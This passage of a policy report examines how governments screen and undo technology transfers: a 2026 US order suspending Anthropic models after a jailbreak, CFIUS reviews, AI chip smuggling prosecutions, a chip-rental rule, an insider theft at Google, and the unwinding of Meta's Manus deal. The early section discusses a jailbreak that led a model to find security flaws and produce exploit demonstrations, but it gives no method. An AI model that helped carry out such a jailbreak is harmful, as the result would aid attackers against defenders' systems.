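The official who spoke to Axios said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks. A source cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) said that another reason for the order was a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the order. The letter cited a law on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against diversion to military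 intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order, and said the rules did not require such a review for this kind of letter. An ordinary licence application also goes to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy.

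Briefly blocking all users can be reasonable if a product gives attackers a dangerous new ability and nobody can tell them from other users, because a few weeks without the product gives defenders time to repair their systems. The strength of this argument depends on how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. All the models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws.

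If those tests are right, blocking Fable kept very little from anyone who wanted to use this technique. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. The tests do not address the suspicion about Chinese access to Mythos, and they could not rule out a more serious jailbreak that nobody had found yet. Anthropic's first response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak.

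Customers meanwhile had to do without the models. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the order did wider harm by showing allied countries that they could lose an American model overnight. This gives them a reason to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones, many of the most popular of which are Chinese. If enough customers did so, the United States would have less control over who uses advanced AI.

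The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5's users regained access the next day.

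Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. False positives continued, because the new classifier stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. But a programmer whose request it blocks gets a notice and an answer from an older model, which is a much smaller loss than having no access at all.

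### Do fast tracks, exemptions and short forms help?

HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the suspension to allow it to collect data on users' citizenship. That data might let Anthropic obey a future order without cutting off Americans, though harmless foreigners would still lose access and users would have to hand over personal data. Governments that screen investments can likewise spare some harmless buyers if they can identify them easily, and they have tried to do so by country, by deal and by investor.

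Exempting whole countries has the best evidence behind it. Eichenauer and Wang found no fall in deals between members of the European Union and the European Free Trade Association, most of which are exempt from screening, but purchases by American firms, which don't have that exemption, did fall. *Selective Scrutiny*, which covers technology purchases in the United States from 2013 to 2023, found that Chinese firms bought far fewer American technology companies after Congress expanded CFIUS's powers in 2018, while purchases by firms from allied countries stayed fairly steady. Chinese buying in rich countries had already peaked in 2016, so the law may not explain the whole decline. Both results suggest that a government can screen some buyers heavily without deterring the rest.

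Exempting buyers by country does not help harmless Chinese buyers, however, and it gives harmful ones a reason to buy through a company in an exempt country. Reviewers can check who owns the company, but then exempt buyers have to supply ownership records and lose some of the exemption's benefit.

CFIUS cleared about two-thirds of short-form declarations in 2025, sparing most buyers who used them a full notice. If CFIUS requests a full notice after a declaration, though, the buyer has spent up to 30 extra days in the process. CFIUS says it cleared 67% of transactions in the first stage, counting declarations and notices together. That figure excludes days lost to government shutdowns, which also delayed buyers who posed no risk.

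The newest attempt to speed up investment from allies and partners is the Known Investor programme, which the Treasury launched as a pilot in 2025. An investor gives CFIUS detailed information about itself before it has a specific deal. When it later files a deal for review, officials already know who owns it and can concentrate on the American business. CFIUS still reviews the deal, so the programme mainly reduces delay and repeated paperwork.

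This should help a large fund that buys several American companies a year, but Tessel, which wants to buy only one, would gain little. The information can also go out of date, because an investor that was independent when officials checked it may later take money from somebody who is not. There is little public evidence so far on how much time the pilot saves, or whether it brings in investors who would otherwise have stayed away.

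## How are forbidden transfers found afterwards?

A review covers only the deals that reach the reviewers, and it usually ends when the deal closes, so the authorities need other ways to find forbidden transfers. They may learn of an unreported purchase from a news story or a commercial database. The only trace of a smuggled chip may be a false packing list, and the evidence of a theft may sit in the employer's computer logs until someone has a reason to read them.

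### Purchases that nobody filed

CFIUS can review a purchase that nobody reported to it, even after the deal closes, if one of its members has reason to think the deal falls within its powers and may raise security concerns. It calls such deals non-notified transactions. Many of the buyers in these deals had no duty to report them.

CFIUS gets its leads from other agencies, members of the public, classified intelligence, the press, Congress, commercial databases and companies that come forward. In 2025, it identified thousands of potential cases this way. It investigated 90 of them to decide whether they deserved an official inquiry, opened inquiries into 62, and requested a filing in nine. In two more cases, the parties filed after hearing from the government but before getting a formal request.

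If Tessel had bought Larkspur without filing, a short news item about the sale might have put the deal among the thousands, and Larkspur's export-controlled cameras might have moved it into the 90. Officials would then have contacted the companies, and if they had learned about the 25% shareholder, they would probably have asked for a filing. The review would then have gone on as usual, except that Tessel would already have owned the designs.

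If "thousands" means only 2,000, fewer than one lead in 20 remained after the first look, and about one in 200 led to a request for a filing. In that sense, nearly all the leads were false alarms, but they put little burden on the companies, most of which never heard from the government. Under Britain's mandatory rules, by contrast, the parties have to prepare a filing even for the first look.

The nine requests don't show how many harmful purchases CFIUS missed. A private fund's purchase of a small stake in a start-up may not appear in any database or newspaper. CFIUS's figures also leave out how long after closing it found each deal. In one known case, the Chinese company Suirui had owned Jupiter Systems for about five years when the President ordered it to sell.

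### Broken conditions

Officials can find forbidden transfers more easily when they have already attached conditions to a deal, because they know which company to watch and what it promised. They also have reason to expect more violations from these companies than from buyers in general, since CFIUS imposes conditions only where it has found a risk.

At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 mitigation agreements and sets of conditions. It ended 23 during the year and substantially changed four. Government agencies do the monitoring, and independent auditors and monitors also check some companies. The agencies made 40 site visits in 2025, enough to cover only about one agreement in six even if they visited no company twice. On a visit, officials interview senior executives and ordinary employees, inspect records and computer systems, and check who can enter the building and log on.

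If CFIUS had approved Tessel's purchase on condition that the shareholder never saw technical information, inspectors could check whether anyone connected to the shareholder had an account on Larkspur's design system, and compare the entry logs with the visitor list. They would find it much harder to learn what authorised people did with their knowledge. An engineer who is allowed to open the designs could describe them to the shareholder over dinner, and Larkspur's systems would not record it.

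When the agencies find a breach, they work with the company to correct it and decide whether to seek a penalty. CFIUS says many breaches lead to no penalty, but its account of compliance in 2025 does not give the number of breaches or how long they lasted. When few breaches are known in a year, outsiders therefore can't tell whether companies complied or the agencies made too few visits.

### How restricted chips reach barred users

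Exporters need a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China, but until November 2026 they generally did not need one to send them to Malaysia or Singapore. A smuggler could therefore name a customer in one of those countries and send the chips on from there.

Federal prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, of moving more than $300 million of servers this way. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the indictment describes a packing list for 27 servers going to Kuala Lumpur and an email, sent soon after they were shipped, in which one of Lui's alleged partners told a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. The alleged smuggling took place in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, and the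 authorities arrested Lui in October 2026. If the indictment is accurate, the alleged partner had admitted the diversion in writing about two years before the arrest.

A Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, has pleaded guilty in a similar case. He and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025 and falsified the shipping papers, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The $160 million includes chips that Hsu only tried to buy, so investigators did not stop all the rest. The department did not say in its announcement what first led investigators to him.

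The same operation led to charges against Fanyue Gong, a New York businessman. Prosecutors say his workers replaced the Nvidia labels on chips in American warehouses with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and prepared the chips for export as generic computer parts. A customs officer who read only the paperwork would have had no reason to stop the shipment.

The Commerce Department can also conduct end-use checks, in which officials visit to see whether goods are where the exporter said they would be. These checks can fail too. In a case involving about $2.5 billion of servers, prosecutors say that the broker Ting-Wei Sun and another man filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers before an inspection. Security cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion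 case*. Sun has pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice and three conspiracy charges, but his two co-defendants have not pleaded guilty.

The dummy servers did not work, so an inspector would have learned more by switching a few on than by counting boxes and reading serial numbers. A false pass does more harm when goods move this fast. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

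### The Megaspeed investigation

Suspicions can also go unresolved for years. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power. In *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Shilov traces it to an offshore unit created in 2023 by 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state investors. The New York Times reported that Megaspeed had spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia chips and had allegedly let Chinese companies use them or sent them on to China.

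The Commerce Department says it opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) describes the later steps, based on a joint statement the Commerce and Justice Departments issued in November 2026. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, American agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments announced no charges in their joint statement.

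The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed received large shipments of chips for eight months after the "no sell" listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia responded that it had the Commerce Department's permission. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the department of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. If the report about the shipments is right, Megaspeed kept receiving chips for more than a year while officials suspected it.

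Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. In December 2025 Nvidia said that an internal review had found no evidence of diversion, and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and operated entirely outside China. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* reports that Singapore's police opened their own investigation the same month. The Financial Times reported that the Chinese technology company Alibaba had lent Megaspeed money through subsidiaries and was its largest customer.

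Chinese engineers could be using the chips over the internet even if every chip is in the right building and no Chinese investor owns shares in Megaspeed. In that case, an end-use check would show nothing missing, and a check on Megaspeed's shareholders would not reveal the connection with Alibaba.

### Renting instead of buying

For years it was unclear whether such rentals were illegal. A 2023 rule barred exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly mention customers who only rented computing time. Many companies concluded that such rentals were legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security now says the 2023 rule has always covered rentals, according to a legal commentary in the National Law Review (2026). If so, some data centres may have been breaking the law without knowing it.

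On 16 November 2026 the Bureau released a new rule that covers rentals directly. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries count too. By the commentary's calculation, 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips would exceed the limit, as would five racks of its newer GB200 system. The limit applies to linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing a customer's work between them.

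"Knows" has a broad meaning here. A chip seller once had to check only its own customer, but now it must also obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, which must cover whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls each one. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the Bureau presumes that the seller knew about a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

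The rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later wants to rent them to a Chinese company above the limit, it will need permission first. A seller that makes a sale without a licence has to warn the buyer about this at the time. Data centres that were already providing such services have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence, according to another commentary in the National Law Review (2026). The Bureau expected the rule to take effect on 19 November, which would make the deadline mid-February 2027.

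These duties create records that investigators can demand later, but they don't let the government see who is using a chip. If a customer hides its owner, the data centre may pass on the false information in good faith. An operator that is part of the scheme can falsify the records, much as prosecutors say Sun and another broker faked a warehouse full of servers. Investigators would then need bank transfers, network traffic or a witness.

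The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, so a false Malaysian customer will no longer be enough to avoid a licence application. Companies based in the United States can still receive chips in those countries without a licence if they meet monthly reporting requirements. The rule formally removed the 2025 control on exporting model weights. Its rental provisions do not cover data centres inside the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found some Chinese-owned companies based there had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

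Some of the burden will fall on honest data centres. Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers dropped Chinese customers who were not on any restricted list. Chip sellers may similarly refuse a data centre whose records are merely untidy.

### An employee at Google

Linwei Ding's theft from Google shows that even a well-defended company can leave evidence of theft unexamined for a long time. Google logged file transfers, ran software to catch leaks, and limited what employees could reach on its network while they were in China. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding got past these defences by copying text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDF files, and uploading those to a personal account. He made the first upload on 21 May 2022 and had taken more than 1,000 files by May 2023.

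Google noticed nothing until 2 December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. He told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google did not yet know about the earlier uploads. Ding resigned on 26 December. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, trial evidence showed that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, which was after he had signed the statement.

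On about 29 December 2023, Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. This tip, rather than network monitoring, led Google to suspend his access, search his network history and find his earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

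The evidence was already in the logs, so if Google had searched Ding's full history on 8 December, when it knew he had taken some files, it could have found the main theft three weeks earlier, before he copied the secrets to his own computer. A company can't examine every employee's uploads by hand, but it can thoroughly search the histories of the few it has already caught taking files.

The jury convicted Ding on 14 counts, but only the seven for theft survived. Besides the prison term, the judge ordered two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. The judge found it hard to accept a sentence without prison, given the seriousness of the offence and the need to deter others, according to Mint's *500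 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### How long discovery takes

Discovery dates are public for only some of these cases. For the others, the table uses the date of the first public step, such as an arrest. Investigators must have known before then.

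| Case | Start | Discovery or first public step | Delay | Source of the tip | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiled purchase: Jupiter Systems | February 2020 | President's order, 2025 | About 5 years | Unknown | Order to sell |
| Broken CFIUS conditions | Varies | No published dates | Unknown | Visits, records and interviews | Correction, sometimes a penalty |
| Diverted chips: Hsu | October 2024 | Guilty plea, October 2025 | About 1 year | Not announced | Guilty plea |
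| Diverted servers: Lui (alleged) | 2023 | Arrest, October 2026 | About 3 years | Unknown | Charges pending |
| Diverted servers: Sun | 2024 | Indictment made public, March 2026 | 1 to 2 years | Unknown | Sun's guilty plea |
| Suspected diversion: Megaspeed | 2023 | Investigation opened, 2024 | About 1 year | Commerce Department monitoring | No charges announced |
| Insider theft: Ding | May 2022 | Search of upload history, December 2023 | 19 months | News of his start-up | Prison term, under appeal |

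These delays are probably shorter than typical, because the table can't include transfers that nobody has found. Even so, the shortest are about a year. Hsu's purchases and exports were spread over about seven months, so an investigator who noticed an early shipment would have had time to stop later ones. Someone who steals model weights may need only a few hours to transfer them over a network, after which there may be nothing left to stop.

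### When investigators accuse the wrong person

Detecting transfers afterwards also produces false positives. These do little harm at the start, when an official compares a company's name with a database, but serious harm once prosecutors bring charges.

During President Trump's first term, the Justice Department ran a programme against Chinese economic espionage called the China Initiative. The department prosecuted a series of American academics of Chinese origin under the programme, but most of these cases failed, according to The Wire China. Rights groups criticised the prosecutions. The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022 and said it would pursue Chinese espionage in other ways.

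A failed prosecution doesn't prove the accused was innocent, because prosecutors must meet a high standard of proof. But if most cases of one type fail, investigators are probably choosing their suspects badly. This can happen when the base rate is low. Many scientists of Chinese origin have former teachers, colleagues or relatives in China, and very few of them steal anything. If investigators treat such ties as grounds for suspicion, most of their suspects will be innocent, like most of the employees who failed the lie detector test in the National Research Council's example.

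An accused scientist is harmed much more than a buyer whose deal closes three months late. An arrest can end a career long before a verdict, and scientists whose charges are dropped don't get back the lost time or legal fees. Other scientists with similar ties may then avoid joint projects with Chinese colleagues or leave the country, so a programme meant to protect American research could drive some researchers away.

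An accusation can also be partly right, as when investigators correctly identified Ding as a thief but prosecutors could not prove that he had meant to help the Chinese government. Prosecutors first charged him with four counts of theft in March 2024, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. In February 2025 they added charges of economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years in prison for each count instead of 10 for theft. Two months later the judge said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The jury convicted Ding of espionage, but the judge overturned those counts. According to Miller (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, the judge called it a rare trial in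 which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence on one element of the crime.

The public knows about this error because prosecutors had to present their evidence in open court, where a judge could reject it. CFIUS reviews deals confidentially, and a buyer that abandons a deal after a private warning gets no such ruling. False accusations may therefore seem more common than wrongly stopped deals because more of them become public.

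## Can a completed transfer be undone?

If officials discover a purchase they would have refused, they can order the buyer to give the company up. The parties can reverse the change in ownership by transferring the shares back. Knowledge is harder to return, because an engineer who has studied another company's software still knows how it works. In April 2026 the Chinese government tried to recover both ownership and knowledge when it ordered Meta, the American owner of Facebook, to give up the AI company Manus.

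### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that can carry out long tasks, such as market research, with little human help. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in China and released the agent in March 2025. Chinese state media compared it to DeepSeek, China's best-known AI developer, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). That spring, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued the company at about $500 million, The Information reported.

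In the summer of 2025, Manus moved its headquarters and core employees to Singapore and closed its operations in China. According to City News Service's *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore*, it also emptied its Chinese social media accounts, and a former employee said a planned partnership with Alibaba's AI model, Qwen, would not go ahead. Other Chinese technology companies have made similar moves to avoid conflicting American and Chinese restrictions.

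Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for about $2 billion. According to Fortune (2025), a Meta spokesperson said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop serving customers in China. These promises may have reassured Americans worried about Chinese influence, but they confirmed to officials in Beijing that a company with Chinese founders and technology was leaving China for good.

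In January the Chinese government said it would investigate whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with Chinese law. The Financial Times later reported that China had stopped two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*. One was Xiao Hong, the chief executive, whom officials had summoned to a meeting, according to Inc. Russia's summary of the newspaper's reporting. Negotiators discussed concessions, including having the founders leave the company.

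On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, prohibited Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus and told the parties to withdraw from it. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Meta responded that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law", according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

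The law firm O'Melveny says this was the first time China had ordered a completed deal undone under its 2021 foreign investment rules. The order referred to the Manus "project" and did not name a company, which the firm takes as a sign that officials were focusing on the underlying Chinese business rather than the Singapore registration. The government could also have used its controls on technology exports and data transfers, but those would not have let it reverse a change of ownership.

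The order gave no reasons, but *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) offers a Beijing lawyer's informed guesses. Manus's engineers had developed much of its technology in China, and exporting it may have required permission. The purchase also moved skilled staff and possibly sensitive data abroad, and officials probably saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to avoid Chinese law.

Under the rules Zhou describes, a foreign buyer must file before it takes control of a Chinese business in a key technology. The three stages of review can take 105 working days, or about five months, and officials can extend the last one. The parties disagreed about whether Manus, which was based in Singapore, counted as a Chinese business, and Meta completed the purchase without clearance. Beijing's order came 119 days later, about as quickly as a decision in an ordinary review, but Meta owned Manus during that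 time.

### Separating the two companies

Beijing gave the parties several weeks to restore the Chinese assets and remove any transferred data and technology from Meta's systems, according to The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Meta had already built Manus's technology into its products, including its advertising systems.

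The two companies separated their computer systems at the start of June, five weeks after the order and five months after Meta took ownership of Manus. Citing Bloomberg, Stan (2026) reports in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that Meta barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data and told its own employees to stop using Manus for internal projects. In an internal memo, Meta told employees to move their existing Manus projects onto its own systems.

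Returning the money was also difficult. Meta had paid Manus's investors, and one of them, Benchmark, had passed its share on to the people whose money it managed. Frank Aquila, an acquisitions lawyer, told The Information that Meta would struggle to recover the money from the investors.

The parties solved this by finding investors to buy the company from Meta. The founders first tried to raise $1 billion, but a group of former investors eventually paid $2 billion, according to Caixin Global's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026), which relied on a person close to Manus for the details. The group included the Chinese technology company Tencent and the investment firms ZhenFund and HSG. Benchmark, the largest shareholder before Meta's purchase, did not take part, and Tencent acquired Benchmark's former stake.

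Unwinding the sale did not restore the previous ownership. Manus's largest shareholder was American before the sale and Chinese after the unwinding. Benchmark apparently kept its profit. Meta got back roughly what it had paid, even though Manus had grown a great deal since the purchase. Its annualised revenue rose from $100 million at the time of the purchase to between $400 million and $500 million by June, according to a media report that Reuters could not verify.

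The Standard's *Manus raises more than US$500 million after Meta exit* reports that Butterfly Effect raised more than $500 million in October. Earlier press reports suggested a valuation of around $4 billion, which the company did not confirm, according to Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026). If that figure is about right, investors valued Manus at roughly twice what Meta had sold it for two months earlier.

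The separation also affected customers. On 11 August, Manus announced in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would delete data that certain users had generated since the day of Meta's purchase, saying that regulations in particular jurisdictions required this. These users could back up their data before the deletion on 23 and 24 August and restore it from 25 August, so the same data could return to Manus once the company had separated from Meta. Manus formally resumed independent operations on 1 September, just over eight months after the purchase, with its founders still in charge.

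### What Meta could not give back

The parties could reverse the parts of the transfer that they could list. They could return the shares, because a register shows who owns them. Administrators could close accounts, and employees could sign new contracts. Meta could also delete Manus's code, but nobody can prove that a deletion removed every copy, which is also true of stolen model weights.

None of this removes what Meta's engineers had learned. They had months to see how Manus divides a large task into small ones and recovers from mistakes, and perhaps to learn which designs its engineers had tried and abandoned. Zhou thinks Manus's main value lay in its algorithms, system architecture and methods for making several AI models work together. Engineers can remember much of this and use it in another product without copying any code.

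The case is an imperfect guide to model weights because Manus appears not to have trained a leading model of its own. *Autonomous Agents Firm Manus AI Regains Independence* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agent coordinates models from other developers, including Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen. Ji Yichao, a co-founder, said in March 2025 that the company used Claude along with copies of Qwen, an open-weight model, that it had fine-tuned, or trained further, for its own purposes. Meta may have received the fine-tuned copies, but anyone can download the models they were based on, so the scarce asset was Manus's know-how.

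A week after Manus became independent, Meta released its own agent, Muse. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can open a browser, fill in forms and keep working after the user closes the app, and each user's agent runs on a separate virtual computer in the cloud. Manus also runs tasks in the cloud after the user disconnects. Twenty days after Muse's release, Manus released a personal agent called Cue, so Meta now competes directly with its former subsidiary.

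Meta says it developed Muse internally from early 2026, which was also when it was absorbing Manus. Huxiu's *Manus续了一命* (2026) points out the overlap but finds no public evidence that Muse contains Manus's code or models. Finance.ua's *Meta запустила ШІ-агента Muse*, citing Reuters, reports that Meta built Muse on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that anyone can use, which could partly explain the resemblance. Several other companies were also developing similar products at the time.

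An inspector could compare the two products' code and might find copied passages. But if a Meta engineer avoided a bad design because a colleague from Manus had explained why it failed, the code would contain no sign of it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much Meta kept, and Beijing probably can't either.

### TikTok, EMCORE and Nexperia

American and Dutch authorities have intervened in completed purchases too, usually much later than the Chinese did with Manus.

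| Company bought | Time from closing to order | Remedy | Had knowledge already moved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 4 months | Resale to former investors, removal of data and technology | Very probably |
| Musical.ly, later part of TikTok | 2 years and 9 months | Order to sell, replaced years later by a joint venture | Yes, some user data |
| EMCORE's chip business | 20 months | Order to sell within 180 days | Yes, partly before the purchase |
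| Nexperia | About 6 years | Government veto over major decisions, later suspended | Reportedly |

The Chinese company ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a video app popular with American teenagers, in November 2017 and merged it into TikTok the next year. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the American business. Two weeks later, China added recommendation technology to its export control list. ByteDance now needed Beijing's permission to sell the part a buyer would have wanted most, the algorithm that chooses which videos each user sees.

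The forced sale stalled, and in 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control of it in the United States. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over responsibility for protecting American users' data and overseeing the algorithm. ByteDance kept 19.9% of the venture, and the American companies Oracle and Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each took 15%. The venture is to retrain the algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud. During the negotiations, a Chinese official said the agreement would include a licence for the algorithm, which would leave ByteDance with the original.

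The American government wanted to stop a Chinese company from deciding what Americans watched and from collecting data about them. It was not trying to take back knowledge of the algorithm, which ByteDance had written itself. A new owner can take over both activities as soon as it gains control, provided it actually controls the algorithm. But it can't recover data that ByteDance's employees have already seen. In December 2022 ByteDance admitted that some of its employees had improperly obtained the data of American journalists.

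The second American case was much smaller. In April 2024 EMCORE sold its indium phosphide chip business, whose chips are used in fibre-optic equipment, for about $2.9 million. The buyer, HieFo, was an American company controlled by a Chinese citizen. On 2 January 2026 the President ordered HieFo to sell, within 180 days, everything it had bought from EMCORE. The Treasury said the purchase could give the owner access to EMCORE's know-how and divert chips from American customers.

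HieFo's chief executive, Genzao Zhang, had been EMCORE's vice-president of engineering, so the buyer's management already had some of the know-how before the purchase. Selling the factory wouldn't remove it. The order could still take away the equipment, the patents and control over future chips. These matter a great deal in chipmaking, because someone who knows how to make a chip still needs a factory to make it.

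In 2019 the Chinese company Wingtech took control of Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips that car manufacturers use in huge numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government invoked a 1952 law on the availability of goods, which let it block any decision to move Nexperia's assets, technology or operations. In the following week an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and placed nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management.

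People familiar with the company told reporters that Nexperia had already sent chip designs and machine settings from its factory in Manchester to a related factory in Shanghai. Wingtech disputes the accusations against it. If the reports are right, the Dutch government acted in time to keep machines and jobs in Europe but too late to keep some of the technology there.

The Dutch order also had consequences that the government seems to have underestimated. Nexperia finished about 70% of its products in China, and on 4 October the Chinese government banned exports from the company's factory there. Car makers began to run short of chips within weeks, and Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico. China started to allow some exports again in November, and the Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November. The European and Chinese parts of the company remained in conflict, and in February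 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a full investigation.

### Companies and information

These cases support the view that governments can undo the purchase of a company but not the spread of information, though both parts of that view need qualifying.

Manus is the best evidence that a company can be recovered. Within about four months of the order, it had new owners, its old founders and its own computer systems. But conditions were favourable, because its former investors were willing to pay $2 billion, its staff had been with Meta only a short time, and its product was software that could run without Meta. ByteDance resisted for more than five years, and the Dutch dispute split Nexperia, a working company, in two. After six years of shared ownership, Nexperia's factories in Europe and China depended on each other, and neither government controlled both.

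An unwinding can at least stop new information from reaching the buyer. Meta may know how Manus worked in May 2026, but it no longer sees what Manus's engineers discover. The field changes so quickly that old know-how loses value, and a competitor who is cut off may soon fall behind. A late order is therefore more useful when the buyer needs a continuing supply of new designs, data or expert help.

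An order to undo a transfer is less useful when the buyer already has a finished product that works by itself. A stolen or transferred model keeps running after the new owner loses contact with the developer. It becomes outdated, but a model that can help with a cyberattack today may still be able to help with one in two years. If the danger comes from what one model can do, an order that arrives after four months may prevent very little of the harm, even if the buyer fully obeys it.

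The speed of the order also matters, mainly in the first days. To keep Manus's know-how from reaching Meta, officials would have had to act before Meta's engineers got access to Manus's systems, and the purchase closed in the same month that Meta announced it. A temporary order to keep the two companies apart during the investigation would have helped more than a faster final decision. Meta separated the systems in June, five weeks after the decision, but a temporary order could have required it to do so in January.

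### Do such orders deter other buyers?

An order to undo a transfer may discourage later buyers even if it recovers little. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the Manus ban could deter American technology companies from similar purchases. O'Melveny also expects a chilling effect, and suggests that some buyers consider approaching the Chinese authorities before closing a deal. If they do, the threat of a later order will lead to more screening in advance without any change in the filing rules.

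The threat of unwinding a purchase deters buyers less if they expect to keep what they learn. Suppose a company expects to gain $300 million if its purchase stands and lose $200 million if a government unwinds it. The company should go ahead unless it thinks the chance of unwinding is above 60%. If its engineers would keep knowledge worth $100 million after an unwinding, the loss falls to $100 million and the threshold rises to 75%. A government could restore the original deterrent by adding a $100 million fine, if it could estimate the value of the knowledge.

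It also needs some hold over the people it wants to deter. China had no authority over Meta's headquarters in California or Manus's in Singapore, but two of the founders were in China and could not leave. Meta also had business to lose. Its social networks are blocked in China, but its annual report shows that it earned about $18 billion in 2024 from customers there, mostly companies advertising to people abroad. HieFo's factory was in California, where American officials could enforce an order. A buyer that has copied what it wanted and has no staff, property or customers in the country has much less to fear.

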